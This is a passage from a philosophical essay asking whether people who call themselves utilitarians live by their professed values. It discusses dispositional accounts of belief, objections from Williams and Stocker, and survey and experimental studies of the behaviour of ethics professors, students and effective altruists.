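Schwitzgebel's own proposal, in *A Dispositional Approach to Attitudes* (2012), is that having an attitude is mainly a matter of having dispositions to act, feel and think that match, well enough and in the right respects, the stereotype for that attitude. The stereotype is the set of properties that ordinary people would regard as characteristic of someone with the attitude. For example, a person who values her marriage will tend to say so, but she will also put time into working through tensions without resentment, be willing to compromise her career, and feel alarm if her husband seems to cool towards her. If she only says so, her husband can fairly complain that she doesn't value the marriage enough.

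The stereotype for valuing everyone's welfare equally presumably includes giving money when it would do a lot of good, being glad to hear that malaria deaths have fallen, and feeling uneasy about a large expense that helps nobody very much. Pavel has a fair number of these dispositions. He reads the charity's reports, votes for parties that favour foreign aid, and was upset when the charity ran short of money. But when his father had a fall in March, Pavel thought about little else for two weeks and hardly noticed the news of a flood that killed several hundred people abroad.

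On Schwitzgebel's view, Pavel "kind of" values everyone's welfare equally. Schwitzgebel compares such cases to a computer that is stable except after a print job, and to a woman who is scrupulously honest except about her dating life. "He's a utilitarian" is a good answer for a student who wants to know which side Pavel will take in a debate, but a poor one for the net charity if it wants to know whether he would cover a shortfall. A careful description has to say how he responds in different situations.

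Other philosophers want a more definite answer. David Hunter thinks that people can have beliefs they repudiate, and he might say that Pavel simply values his father above strangers and disapproves of doing so. Schwitzgebel sees the appeal of this view. If he had to choose, he would say that Juliet has the racist belief, because it fits her daily behaviour better. But he thinks this answer leaves out how she reasons and which side she takes in an argument, which are also part of believing something.

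Darrell Rowbottom holds that a person's confidence in a belief can vary sharply with context, and describes two ways this could happen in *How Might Degrees of Belief Shift?* On this view, Pavel might be a utilitarian at his desk but not at the bedside. Schwitzgebel objects that we also want to know a person's general attitude, including when she is mowing the lawn and thinking about neither side of the question. A person can also have both responses at once, as Pavel does when he pays the nurse and works out how many nets the money would have bought.

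One could also say that Juliet believes both things, but Schwitzgebel finds this merely confusing, because the two beliefs contradict each other. Pavel's case is different, since he can value the welfare of strangers and also have a special attachment to his father without contradiction. On the evidence so far, he does value everyone's welfare to some extent, but it isn't the only thing he values for its own sake.

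Schwitzgebel admits that his disagreement with the intellectualists is partly about words, and much of his case is practical. He thinks that people who equate their attitudes with what they endorse get a "noxiously comfortable" view of themselves. That is a reason to use "believe" and "value" as he does, but someone who mainly wants to predict debates could reasonably use them differently. Ngo's definition of values depends on what an agent considers desirable. Pavel is quite a good example of a systematiser if that means what he judges desirable on reflection, but a bad one if it means the whole pattern. Some of Ngo's disagreement with Kulveit may come from this ambiguity. The whole pattern is the better measure here, because the question is whether people who call themselves utilitarians live as the word suggests.

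Schwitzgebel's measure seems too strict in giving feelings and spontaneous reactions the same standing as conduct. His 2017 paper describes Daniel, a graduate student who passionately believes that low-paid workers deserve as much respect as lawyers and professors. Daniel corners a busser in a diner to tell him that clearing tables is as valuable as philosophy. He tries to be respectful, but it takes effort and he sounds condescending, which is a real failure to show respect. A lack of feeling would matter less in Pavel's case. If he moved the nurse's money to the net charity every month, he would have a good claim to live by utilitarianism even if he felt no warmth towards the children and had to force himself.

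### Yudkowsky's charge

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about rationality and AI, is less forgiving of people who profess a single value. His *Fake Utility Functions* (2007) criticises anyone who claims to have found the "One Great Moral Principle" from which all other values follow. He mostly met such people when they proposed a simple goal for a superintelligent machine. One imagined proponent wants the machine to maximise complexity. Asked about mothers' love for their children, he replies that the machine will see how complex the relationship is and therefore encourage it.

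Yudkowsky finds two faults with this. First, the proponent stopped searching when he reached an answer he liked, whereas a machine that really pursued complexity would go on to check whether anything else was more complex than family life. Second, he justifies complexity by its tendency to produce parental love, which suggests that he valued parental love all along. If he valued complexity, he would say that a mother's love is good only because it is complex, and that it would lose its value if it became simpler.

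Suppose Pavel pays 18,000 euros a year for his father's nurse and tells his friends that the world is happier when people look after their parents. He is justifying devotion by its effect on welfare, as a utilitarian should. But he chose the nurse first and found the utilitarian argument afterwards, without looking for the use of the money that would produce the most welfare.

The direction of someone's argument is weaker evidence of what they value than Yudkowsky suggests. As he points out, people who want to persuade others usually start from what the others already accept. Agreement with common intuitions is also a standard reason for accepting a moral theory. A physicist may defend general relativity because it predicts Mercury's orbit correctly, without caring more about Mercury than about gravity. Similarly, someone might first accept utilitarianism because it explains why parental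 love is good, and only later come to value welfare for its own sake. To find out whether they have, we would have to see what they do when welfare and parental love conflict.

Yudkowsky also argues that people have many values, and that a mother needs no moral philosophy to love her daughter. This is surely right about where people start, and Ngo would agree, but it leaves open whether they can later subordinate those values to one principle. One commenter on the post describes trying to do this. He writes down the fewest values that might cover his morality, looks for places where they don't match it, and often decides that he should change his actual morality rather than the list, though he doesn't report whether it did change.

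### The utilitarian's defence

Pavel can reply that Yudkowsky and Schwitzgebel have misunderstood what utilitarianism asks of him. The argument goes like this:

1. Utilitarianism is a standard for judging which acts are right. It is not a procedure for making decisions.
2. People often produce more welfare when they act from love, loyalty or habit than when they try to maximise welfare.
3. So a utilitarian can have utilitarian reasons for acting from love, loyalty or habit, and someone who acts from them can still be a utilitarian.

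The first premise seems accurate as an account of the theory. The definition of utilitarianism doesn't cover what a person should think about when she acts. Someone who wants the most welfare may do better not to aim at it all day, just as someone who wants to sleep well does better not to lie in bed trying to sleep.

R. M. Hare developed this idea in *Moral Thinking* (1981) by distinguishing two levels of moral thought. On the intuitive level, people follow fairly simple principles they have learned, such as keeping promises and looking after their parents. On the critical level, they use utilitarian reasoning to choose those principles and to settle conflicts between them. Hare thought that people are too ignorant, hurried and biased in their own favour to reason critically about every act. He concluded that they should mostly rely on good intuitive principles, which for Pavel at the bedside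 means simply being a good son.

Michael Stocker thought that separating reasons from motives in this way makes people's lives much worse. In a 1976 essay, *The Schizophrenia of Modern Ethical Theories*, he imagines a patient who is bored and lonely in hospital. A friend visits, and the patient is delighted until he realises that the friend came out of duty, or because he knew of nobody who needed cheering up more. Stocker concluded that someone who acts on the reasons such theories supply will miss out on love and friendship, while someone who acts from love will have motives unconnected to what he thinks justifies his actions. He thought that in a good life, reasons and motives are in harmony.

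A utilitarian can count this lack of harmony as one more loss of welfare and accept it if the benefits are larger. So Stocker's objection may not refute the theory, but it is a bigger problem for Pavel's claim to be a utilitarian. Many people who have never heard of utilitarianism look after their fathers out of love. If the utilitarian justification never affects what Pavel does or feels, it is hard to see why he is a utilitarian and they are not.

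Some utilitarians deny that their reasons and motives have to differ. *The Alienation Objection*, a chapter of the online textbook utilitarianism.net, describes a "subsumption strategy", which treats direct concern for particular people as already part of utilitarian motivation. Caring about everyone means caring about each person, including Pavel's father. This could explain why a utilitarian visits a sick man for the man's own sake. It can't explain the nurse, because Pavel gives his father's comfort far more weight than the children's lives.

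### Love, commitment and the second premise

Even Williams accepts much of the second premise. He thinks people find happiness by being involved in something other than happiness. His examples of such commitments include a person, a cause, a career and "the pursuit of danger". He adds that a utilitarian researcher might well discover that committed people are happier than others. If so, a utilitarian should want people to have commitments.

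Derek Parfit gave the best-known description of how this can lead to wrong acts in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). He imagines Clare, who gives her child a benefit when she could have given a stranger a much greater one. On a consequentialist view (one that judges acts by their consequences alone, as utilitarianism does), she acts wrongly. But she acts from love for her child, and it would be worse if she got rid of that love. Parfit calls this blameless wrongdoing. Pavel can therefore admit that the nurse isn't the best use of his money and that paying her is wrong, while holding that it would be worse to make himself into a man who wouldn't pay her.

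It is less clear that he would be right. The premise supports loving one's father, but it doesn't settle how much a loving son should spend. Pavel could love his father just as much, move him to the public home and visit every other day. To defend paying for the nurse, he would need to show that cutting the spending would damage the love or something else of great value, and he hasn't tried to.

Williams's main objection concerns conflicts between a person's commitments and the calculation of welfare. In his example, George hates chemical and biological warfare but could take a job researching it. If he refuses, someone else will do the work, with worse results. A utilitarian counts the satisfaction George gets from his commitment as one item among many and finds that the others outweigh it. Williams thinks it absurd to ask a man to give up a project he has built his life around because of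 how other people's projects affect the calculation. Giving it up would cut him off from the convictions he acts on, and so attack his integrity. The objection does not rest on how terrible George would feel, since a utilitarian would count that too.

This creates a dilemma for Pavel. His devotion does his father good partly because his father can rely on it. If Pavel would drop it whenever the figures changed, it isn't really a commitment and may not have the good effects that justified it. If he would keep it whatever the figures were, something other than utilitarianism determines what he does.

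Railton (1984), in *Alienation, Consequentialism, and the Demands of Morality*, offers a way between the two with his "sophisticated consequentialist", who is committed to living a life that is in fact good by consequentialist standards but has no special wish to think like a consequentialist. In one of his examples, Juan lives apart from his wife Linda during the week and considers an extra trip to see her because she is unhappy, though the fare might do more good if he gave it to Oxfam. Juan goes because he loves her. Railton argues that the trip may be wrong even though it came from the character a consequentialist should want Juan to have. But Juan must also be someone who would try to change his way of life if he came to think it was morally indefensible.

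Dean Cocking and Justin Oakley think this still leaves Juan an inadequate friend. In *Indirect consequentialism, friendship, and the problem of alienation* (1995), they argue that kinds of relationship differ partly in the conditions that govern them. On their view, giving Juan warmer day-to-day motives won't solve the problem, because his friendships remain subject to a consequentialist condition.

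Cocking and Oakley may well be right, and a utilitarian who wants to be a perfect friend should worry about that. But the condition that makes Juan an imperfect friend also makes him a consequentialist, rather than just a man who loves his wife and holds an opinion about ethics.

Parfit's argument about self-effacing theories leads to a similar conclusion. A theory is self-effacing if it implies that people should make themselves believe some other theory, because they would then do better by the original theory's standard. If utilitarianism were self-effacing, a committed utilitarian might arrange to forget it and become, say, a sincere deontologist. Parfit points out that utilitarianism could still be true. However, the new deontologist would no longer be a utilitarian in any useful sense, even if changing himself was right by utilitarian standards. The defence can show that a utilitarian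 has reason to acquire other motives, but not that everyone who has those motives and uses utilitarian vocabulary is a utilitarian.

### How much the defence can excuse

Without some limit, Pavel could use the same argument to excuse almost anything. He could spend the 1,500 euros on a sailing boat and say that rested people do more good over a lifetime, or give nothing to strangers and say that generous people burn out.

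Schwitzgebel faces a similar problem with dispositions, which people show only when other things are equal. Someone who believes that the ice is thin will normally warn other skaters, but he may keep quiet because the sun stops him from seeing them, or because he would enjoy watching them fall in. His silence wouldn't count against his believing it in either case. But if we allowed an excuse for every exception, we could say that anyone believed anything. Schwitzgebel's rough suggestion is to reject an excuse when accepting it would make the generalisation useless. By that standard, the utilitarian defence excuses Pavel only if there is some conduct it wouldn't excuse.

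A single month's payment to the nurse is weak evidence that Pavel is not a utilitarian, since Clare and Juan also do things they could not justify by the consequences of the act alone. The evidence is stronger if his motives stay the same after he clearly sees that they reduce welfare and has had time to respond.

Suppose Pavel's father develops dementia and no longer knows whether he is at home. The doctor says he would be just as content in the public care home. Pavel could move him, visit as often as before, and free 18,000 euros a year. If Pavel delays for a few months and then moves him, unhappily, his concern for welfare seems to govern his devotion in roughly the way Railton describes. If he finds a new argument for keeping the nurse, and then another when that one fails, it probably doesn't. Smart accuses utilitarians of "rule worship" when they stick to a generally useful rule even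 though they know that breaking it would do more good. One could make much the same complaint about someone who keeps up a generally useful attachment in a form that has long stopped being useful.

Pavel himself has to know what his choice gives up. If he honestly doubts the charity's figures, his spending shows less about his values. But we can ask whether his doubts depend on what he would have to do if the figures were right. If he checks every estimate that favours the nets and none that favours the nurse, his doubts are part of the evidence that he isn't a utilitarian.

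Whether Pavel is a utilitarian also depends partly on his feelings. If an audit found that the nets save a tenth as many lives as he had believed, he might well be relieved, because the money he spends on the nurse would have saved fewer lives than he thought. But someone who values those lives would also be disappointed that they are so much harder to save. If Pavel feels only relief, he seems to have cared about the figures mainly because they made him look bad.

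We could also ask whether he accepts the defence from other people. A colleague who spends as much on an elderly horse could say that attachments like hers make the world better and that she would be a worse person without them. If Pavel rejects this at once, he needs to explain why his own case is different, and a utilitarian would have to justify the answer "he's my father".

### Weakness of will, hypocrisy and lack of the value

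If Pavel kept the nurse on after she stopped making any difference to his father, we could still explain it in more than one way.

He might be weak-willed, meaning that he judges he should stop, wants on the whole to stop, and fails when the time comes. We would then expect him to regret failing and perhaps to take precautions, such as setting up an automatic donation to the charity on payday. We would also expect him to act on his principle when nothing tempts him otherwise. For example, if his employer let him choose where a company donation went, he would choose the net charity.

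A hypocrite claims a standard to gain credit, or to criticise others, without seriously trying to meet it. If Pavel were one, his behaviour would vary with his audience, and he might give generously when the charity published a list of donors and stop when it didn't. He might still care about strangers, since people also exaggerate concerns they really have.

Or Pavel might be sincere but lack the value. The arguments for utilitarianism convince him and he enjoys defending them, but the welfare of strangers gives him almost no motivation to act. He doesn't struggle over the nurse. When his employer lets him choose where the company donation goes, he gives it to the local football club without thinking about it, and he is surprised when a friend asks why. Choices like this one, which require no sacrifice from him, help distinguish him from a weak-willed utilitarian because he can't blame temptation.

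These explanations can overlap. Schwitzgebel suspects that some cases of apparent weakness of will are really in-between cases of belief, and he suggests looking at how wide a range of situations the lapses occur in and whether the person's other judgements follow the same pattern. If Pavel gives in once, when his father begs to stay at home, that looks like ordinary weakness. It looks more like an in-between case of belief if the evidence for the nets also seems a little worse to him every time the nurse's fee goes up.

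People who call themselves utilitarians may also be saying what they are trying to become. Schwitzgebel observes that avowing an attitude is partly a commitment to live up to it, and that the beliefs that matter most morally change "slowly, painfully, effortfully". He sincerely says, for example, that he values family over work, but he leaves for work early and comes home late, his mind wanders to philosophy on family holidays, and his growing reputation pleases him more than his son's successes at school. For someone who calls himself a utilitarian in this sense, how much of the money goes to the nurse this year matters less than whether he is doing anything to change the proportion.

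## How ethicists and self-described utilitarians behave

Nobody has observed a large group of utilitarians to see whether they live by their theory. Researchers know a good deal about ethics professors, who argue about moral principles for a living and often have firm opinions on what people should eat and give to charity. If thinking hard about ethics tends to reorganise people's motives, the effect should show in how these professors behave.

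### What ethics professors say and do

Schwitzgebel and Rust (2014), in *The Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors*, compared 198 ethicists with 208 other philosophers and 167 professors from other departments on eight issues: membership of academic societies, voting, keeping in touch with one's mother, vegetarianism, organ and blood donation, answering students' emails, giving to charity, and honesty in answering the survey itself. An earlier version, *The Self-Reported Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors* (2011), gives detailed figures.

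In early 2009, the researchers wrote to 980 professors in five American states, and 58 per cent replied. The questionnaire first asked how morally good or bad various acts were, and only later what the respondents did themselves. The online version had no back button, so people couldn't soften a judgement once they saw that it applied to them. For some issues, the researchers also had direct evidence of how professors behaved. Over almost a year, they had sent many of the same professors up to three emails that appeared to come from students asking about office hours, choosing a major or a future course.

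| | Ethicists | Other philosophers | Other professors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Called regularly eating mammals bad (%) | 60 | 45 | 19 |
| Said they ate no mammal meat (%) | 27 | 20 | 13 |
| Said they ate it at their last evening meal (%) | 37 | 33 | 45 |
| Called giving away 10% of income good (%) | 89 | 85 | 73 |
| Share of income a typical professor should give (%) | 5.9 | 4.8 | 4.8 |
| Share of income they said they gave (%) | 3.7 | 2.6 | 3.6 |
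| Called not answering students' emails bad (%) | 83 | 83 | 85 |
| Said they answered at least 95% of them (%) | 82 | 83 | 87 |
| Average replies to the three test emails | 1.9 | 1.8 | 1.9 |

(The shares of income are geometric means, which leave out anyone who answered zero.)

Ethicists' opinions and conduct differ most clearly over meat. Ethicists were three times as likely as professors outside philosophy to call eating mammals bad, but the difference in what the two groups had eaten the previous evening was small enough to be chance. More ethicists said they ate no meat at all, but the researchers had some reason to distrust what people said about a typical week. Of the respondents who said they ate meat at one meal a week, 21 per cent had eaten it the previous evening. If their answers had been accurate, the figure should have been 14 per cent at most.

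The ethicists' opinions were related to what they ate, though. Of those who thought eating mammals was bad, 27 per cent had eaten mammal meat at their last evening meal, compared with 52 per cent of the rest. Across all three groups, twelve people gave eating mammals the worst possible rating, and none of them had eaten mammal meat at that meal. This could mean that their principles kept them from eating meat, or that people who don't eat it find it easier to condemn.

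Ethicists set a higher standard for charitable giving than the other groups did. Only 9 per cent of them thought that a typical professor had no need to give anything, compared with about a quarter of each other group. Yet they reported giving about as much as professors outside philosophy, and the correlation between what they recommended and what they gave was weaker (0.33, compared with 0.62 for professors outside philosophy). The researchers also offered half of the people they contacted a ten-dollar donation to a charity of the respondent's choice for completing the survey. Ethicists replied at the same rate, 59 per cent, with or without the offer. But ten dollars is very little, and someone who ignored the offer could still be giving thousands to charity.

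The emails show that people's descriptions of their own behaviour can be far from accurate. Of 122 professors who said they answered every student email and had received all three test messages, only 31 per cent had replied to all three. People who thought it bad to leave students unanswered replied to 63 per cent of the messages, compared with 61 per cent for those who did not. Some professors later explained that they had taken "student" to mean a student whose name they recognised, which would explain part of the gap. Still, people's answers about meat and charity probably also make their behaviour sound better than it is. The comparison between ethicists and other philosophers is more reliable than the raw figures, because both groups gave suspicious answers about equally often.

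The same pattern appears in other areas of life. Schwitzgebel and Rust (2014), in *The Behavior of Ethicists*, pooled seventeen measures from their studies, including unreturned library books, unpaid conference fees and rubbish left in meeting rooms. On average, ethicists broke the relevant norm 30.1 per cent of the time and other philosophers 31.0 per cent. Schwitzgebel and Rust acknowledge that they chose the measures partly for convenience and don't know, for example, whether ethicists speak more gently to their children.

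### The replications and vegetarianism

Schoenegger and Wagner (2019), in *The moral behavior of ethics professors*, asked 417 professors in German-speaking countries similar questions. On most issues, ethicists again behaved no better than their colleagues. They recommended giving 6.9 per cent of income to charity and reported giving 4.6 per cent. Unlike ethicists in America, they were not consistently stricter in their opinions than their colleagues, and on some issues they were more lenient.

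Vegetarianism was an exception. German-speaking ethicists condemned eating meat more strongly and reported eating less of it, though nobody verified their reports. Philosophical arguments about animals may have persuaded them to eat less meat, or vegetarians may be more likely to go into ethics.

A third survey, *The moral behavior of ethics professors* (Hou, Ding and Yu, 2022), covered mainland China. Ethicists there reported eating meat at 5.2 meals a week, compared with 6.6 for professors outside philosophy, but the groups didn't clearly differ in what they had eaten at their last dinner. Only five of the 368 respondents thought that regularly eating mammals was bad, and only one of them was an ethicist, so the ethicists who ate less meat mostly weren't following a principle against it. Ethicists also reported giving 7.0 per cent of their income to charity, compared with 3.9 per cent for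 other philosophers and 5.0 per cent for other professors. Only 8 per cent of the people contacted replied, and they may have been unusually conscientious.

### How much ethicists can tell us about utilitarians

Most ethicists aren't utilitarians. When Schwitzgebel and Rust asked the American philosophers which kind of moral theory they found most appealing, 14 per cent chose consequentialism, 23 per cent deontology and 29 per cent virtue ethics, which focuses on good character. Nearly a third had no settled view. A deontologist who gives away 3 per cent of her income may be doing everything her theory requires.

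The consequentialists were no less likely than the deontologists or virtue ethicists to have eaten mammal meat at their last evening meal, although utilitarians have helped to lead the philosophical case against eating meat. The figures were 38 per cent for consequentialists, 34 per cent for deontologists and 38 per cent for virtue ethicists. This is the nearest thing in these surveys to a direct test of Kulveit's suspicion that professing a theory predicts little about conduct, and the result fits his suspicion. But the comparison includes fewer than sixty consequentialists and covers only one meal each. Calling a theory "broadly most appealing" is also a much weaker claim than saying that one lives by it.

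A few people could also live by their theory without it showing in the average. Schwitzgebel and Rust had sometimes heard that ethicists might divide into saints and sinners, who would cancel each other out in the average. They scored everyone on seven kinds of conduct and found the same spread of scores in all three groups, so there was no sign of a large split. But the score included things like voting and phoning one's mother and left out charity, so someone who gave away half her salary could have had an ordinary score.

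### Why so much reflection might change so little

Rust and Schwitzgebel (2013), in *The Moral Behavior of Ethicists and the Power of Reason*, discuss five explanations and decline to choose between them.

The first explanation is Haidt's. He thinks that intuition and emotion mostly settle what we do and approve of, and that reasoning then finds arguments for what we have already decided, as a lawyer does for a client. He cites the research on ethicists in support. But if ethicists adopted their principles purely to justify their habits, it would be strange for so many of them to condemn eating meat and then eat it. Kulveit's picture of a verbal part in conflict with others explains this more easily, because a part with its own aims can disapprove of what the rest of the person does.

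Another possibility is that reflection changes behaviour only on the specific question a person reflects on. An ethicist who spends years on the treatment of animals might well change her diet, while one who studies runaway trolleys may never have to act on her conclusions. The German vegetarians fit this explanation. So do the audiences at sessions on environmental ethics, where 3 per cent of people left rubbish behind, compared with 12 per cent at other philosophy sessions, though the 3 per cent was two people out of 67. Systematisation in Ngo's sense should have broader effects, since someone who came to care about welfare in general would have a reason to change in many areas at once.

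Perhaps ethicists use their skills to work out what is morally permissible rather than what would be best. Rust and Schwitzgebel imagine a man on the sofa while his spouse does the dishes. He knows it would be better to help, and wonders only whether he has to. If he concludes that he must get up about as often as he concludes that he can stay, this thinking could make him better at avoiding wrongdoing without making him any more helpful. This may be true of many ethicists, but it can't excuse a strict utilitarian, for whom staying on the sofa is wrong whenever getting up would produce more welfare.

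The fourth explanation is that ethicists started out behaving worse than other people. People with weak moral feelings might be drawn to ethics because they have to work out by argument what others find obvious, and studying it might bring their behaviour up to average. The last explanation is that reasoning sometimes improves people's conduct and otherwise gives them excuses. A philosopher who talks herself into voting in a tedious local election may also talk herself into not returning a library book, and the effects might roughly cancel out.

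We need an experiment to separate these explanations, because a survey of established professors doesn't show how the same people would have behaved without philosophy.

### Students who studied the ethics of eating meat

Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer (2020), in *Do Ethics Classes Influence Student Behavior?*, ran a study with 1,332 students in four large philosophy classes. (Singer is the utilitarian Peter Singer, who has argued against eating meat since the 1970s.) Some students studied the ethics of eating meat, and the rest studied charitable giving. Each group read a philosophical article, could watch a related video, and had a fifty-minute discussion with a teaching assistant.

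The students didn't know that the researchers would later examine anonymised records of their campus dining card purchases, Scientific American reported. They therefore had no reason to change what they bought to impress the researchers. In early figures that Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer (2019) posted online, 43 per cent of the students who had studied meat agreed that eating the meat of factory-farmed animals is unethical, compared with 29 per cent of the charity group. The researchers had records of 5,981 purchases of at least $4.99, made by 476 students. Among those who had studied meat, the share of purchases containing meat fell from 52 to 45 per cent, while in the charity group it stayed at 52 per cent.

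This is stronger evidence than anything in the surveys of professors, since it compares conduct before and after teaching and doesn't rely on self-reports. It counts against the view that moral instruction never affects what people do, but it doesn't establish whether the argument caused the change. According to Daily Nous' *Moral Philosophy Courses Can Change Students' Behavior*, the philosopher Bradford Cokelet took the result as evidence that "reason can be in the driver's seat for some people". Schwitzgebel, who had predicted no effect, thought the video's emotional force was a more likely cause than the argument.

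Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer (2023), in *Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics*, had 730 students read and discuss an argument for vegetarianism by the philosopher James Rachels, and showed half of them a film with footage from factory farms. Before the lesson, 37 per cent agreed that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical. A few days afterwards 54 per cent did, with no difference between those who had seen the film and those who hadn't. Among the 113 students whose purchase records were available, meat fell from 30 to 23 per cent of everything they bought, while it stayed level in a comparison group who hadn't had the lesson. The film may have made the effect on purchases somewhat larger, but the sample was too small to be sure.

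So students seem to have changed their opinions, and probably what they ate for lunch, without seeing the footage. But the lesson involved more than an argument. A student who spends fifty minutes hearing classmates worry about factory farms also learns what those classmates think of people who eat meat, and may change her lunch order for that reason.

The effect might also have faded, though a study by the economist Andrew Jalil and his colleagues is some evidence that such effects can last. They gave American college students a talk about the effects of meat on the climate and on health, and the students bought less meat than a control group for the next three years. But students could have responded to that talk out of concern for their own health.

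The students could buy less meat without becoming utilitarians or unifying their values. Rachels's argument relies on the modest principle that it is wrong to cause pain without a good enough reason, which most people already accept. The students may simply have given more weight to an existing concern for animals when choosing lunch. In the first experiment, the group that studied charity and the group that studied meat also had similar opinions about charity after the lessons. Unless the meat lesson happened to shift those opinions by the same amount, the charity lesson did very little. Argument can evidently change behaviour, but its effects seem uneven, and these changes look more like adjustments to one value among several than the adoption of a system of values.

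### What effective altruists believe and give

Effective altruists are closer to the people whom Ngo and Kulveit were arguing about. The research organisation Rethink Priorities regularly surveys them, and in 2019 about 70 per cent of respondents chose utilitarianism from a list of four moral views. About another 10 per cent chose some other form of consequentialism. No survey of ethicists has found figures close to these, though choosing utilitarianism from a list is not the same as saying that only welfare matters.

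Effective altruists disagree about priorities despite their shared outlook. Rethink Priorities' *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?* reports that over a third of respondents to the 2024 survey put climate change near the top, while a similar share thought it should get little or no funding. Two people who both want the most welfare can disagree about which work produces it, so this split isn't good evidence that respondents have different ultimate values.

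How much they give is more revealing. In an early survey of the movement, the median donation for 2013 was 450 dollars, and 84 respondents had given at least a tenth of their income. In later surveys, the typical gift was a few per cent of income, close to what American ethics professors reported. Many effective altruists were students when they answered, and some have taken badly paid jobs because they think their work does more good than their money would. Even so, few of them keep giving until another euro would do as much good at home as abroad, as strict utilitarianism seems to require.

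Consequentialist beliefs do seem to go with somewhat larger gifts to charity. In a survey of readers of LessWrong, a rationalist forum whose readership overlaps heavily with the effective altruism movement, consequentialists were no more likely than others to give something. But 12.5 per cent of them reported giving a thousand dollars or more, compared with 7.7 per cent of the rest. The difference remained after allowing for age, income and religion.

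Thousands of people, many of them effective altruists, have promised through the organisation Giving What We Can to donate at least a tenth of their income for the rest of their working lives. Not all of them keep the promise. Peter Hurford's analysis of the 2018 survey of effective altruists found many respondents who had taken the pledge but did not report giving a tenth in the previous year. Giving What We Can's own evaluation of the years 2020 to 2022 found that fewer pledgers record donations as time passes. Those who continue tend to give more as they get older and richer, so average giving per pledger didn't decline. The average is a weaker guide to what the typical pledger does, because a few wealthy people can keep it high while others stop giving. Some people who stop recording their donations may also still be giving.

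Even someone who keeps the pledge may have other values that guide how she uses the remaining 90 per cent of her income. We would expect a fixed share from someone who cares strongly about strangers but also wants a house, holidays and piano lessons for her children. It would be a strange coincidence if giving exactly 10 per cent always produced the most welfare. If she is a utilitarian who thinks a simple rule is easier to keep and to recommend, she should be willing to raise the figure when her salary doubles and she could easily keep to a higher one.

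Toby Ord, the philosopher who co-founded Giving What We Can, decided in 2009 to live on about 20,000 pounds a year and give away whatever he earned above that. Someone who pledges a tenth of their income keeps most of any pay rise, but under his rule Ord gives all of it away. Whatever he calls his moral theory, this is much closer to how someone with a systematised concern for welfare would use their money.

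### Utilitarians with other goals

Peter Singer is probably the best-known living utilitarian, and he gives away a large part of his income. Michael Specter reported in a 1999 *New Yorker* profile that Singer and his sister were paying for home carers for their mother, who had Alzheimer's disease. By the standards of Singer's own books, the money could have done far more good elsewhere. Singer told Specter that such decisions were perhaps harder than he had thought, because "it is different when it's your mother". He later pointed out that he was not the only person making the decision, and his sister's part in it makes the case less clear than Pavel's. Still, his remark to Specter doesn't sound like a calculation, and the more natural reading is that he cares a great deal about everyone's welfare and also, separately, about his mother.

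Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, is a possible case on the other side. He called himself a utilitarian and said he wanted to get rich in order to give the money away. A jury convicted him of fraud in 2023. At the trial, his former colleague Caroline Ellison testified that he didn't think rules against lying and stealing fitted into his utilitarianism. This closely resembles Ngo's example of a person who comes to treat honesty as only a means and starts lying when it seems useful. But when a journalist asked him, after FTX collapsed, whether his talk of ethics had mostly been a front, he replied that a lot of it had. Utilitarianism may have weakened his honesty, or he may have wanted money and status and found a theory that excused what he was doing. His own statements can't settle which, since he had reasons to say different things to different people.

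Other effective altruists say that doing good is only one of their aims. Julia Wise, who has worked for years on the movement's community and gives away a large share of her income, wrote a 2019 essay called *You have more than one goal, and that's fine*. She wants to improve the world, but also to enjoy time with her children, be a good spouse and feel close to her friends. When she gives to a friend's fundraiser for a sick uncle, she counts it as supporting the friendship and takes the money from her personal budget. She has a separate budget for doing as much good as possible, and she chooses where to give it based on evidence, even if she has no personal connection with the cause.

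Within that second budget, Wise acts much as a utilitarian would, and someone who saw only her donations might think she had a single value. But she has several goals, has noticed that they compete, and has given each of them some time and money. She doesn't justify Sunday pancakes with her children by claiming that they make her a more effective donor, as a utilitarian would have to. She also doesn't sound like someone whose verbal part is suppressing the rest of her.

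Tyler Alterman, an early organiser in the movement, reached a similar position with more difficulty. In *Effective altruism in the garden of ends* (2022), he describes a period in which the duty to help took over his life, and love, dancing and other pleasures counted only as means to helping. When he looked for the source of this duty, he found nothing outside himself. He already wanted other people to flourish, and had been harshly forcing himself to pursue it. He came to see their flourishing as one of several things he wanted for their own sake, and no longer thought the others had to serve it.

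For the time he describes, Alterman fits Kulveit's account better than anyone else here. He sincerely held a principle and organised his life around it, but his other motives persisted and eventually resurfaced. If Ngo's process had finished in him, he would have stopped wanting love and dancing for their own sake, and it seems he never did. Still, people who found a single goal unbearable have more reason to write about it than people who are content with one, so any effective altruists who gave up their other goals years ago and haven't missed them may not have written about it.

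## Whether answers to moral dilemmas predict choices with real consequences

Wise and Alterman can only tell us about themselves. To study more people, psychologists have mostly asked students and members of the public whether it would be right to sacrifice one person to save several. They usually call a yes "utilitarian", even if the person answering has never heard of utilitarianism. If these answers express a value that people live by, they should predict what the same people do when someone could actually get hurt.

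### What a "utilitarian" answer measures

Psychologists call such cases sacrificial dilemmas. Conway, in *Cognitive Science of Philosophy Symposium*, gives examples such as killing a baby to save a village, or giving people a vaccine that will harm a few of them and save many more. Someone might accept the killing because she cares about everyone in the village, or because killing a baby bothers her less than it bothers most people.

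Kahane and his colleagues argued in 2015 that answers to these dilemmas have little to do with concern for everyone's welfare. In their studies, people who accepted sacrificing others in more of the dilemmas tended to score higher on psychopathic traits and to be more tolerant of clear wrongdoing in business. They also gave less to charity and identified less with humanity as a whole. They were no more likely than anyone else to accept other demands of utilitarianism, such as giving up a lot to help distant strangers.

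In 2018, Kahane and colleagues published the Oxford Utilitarianism Scale, a nine-statement questionnaire that measures two attitudes separately. Five statements measure impartial beneficence, or equal concern for everyone, such as the statement that it is wrong to keep money you don't really need when it could do other people a great deal of good. The other four measure instrumental harm, the willingness to harm some people in order to benefit more, and one of these would permit torturing an innocent person to stop a bomb that would kill hundreds. Utilitarianism requires both attitudes, but among the general public they were only weakly correlated, and empathic people tended to score higher on beneficence and lower on harm. Trolley cases test only the willingness to harm, so Pavel could accept every sacrifice in a trolley questionnaire and still pay for his father's nurse.

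Paul Conway, Joshua Greene and two colleagues replied to the 2015 paper in 2018. They said that they had always used "utilitarian" for any answer that favours the greater good, whatever the motive behind it. They also used a method called process dissociation, which adds dilemmas where the harm would do too little good to justify it. Let h be the share of harmful acts a person rejects when the harm would do more good than damage, and n the share she rejects when it would do less. Two scores follow:

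U = n − h

D = h / (1 − U)

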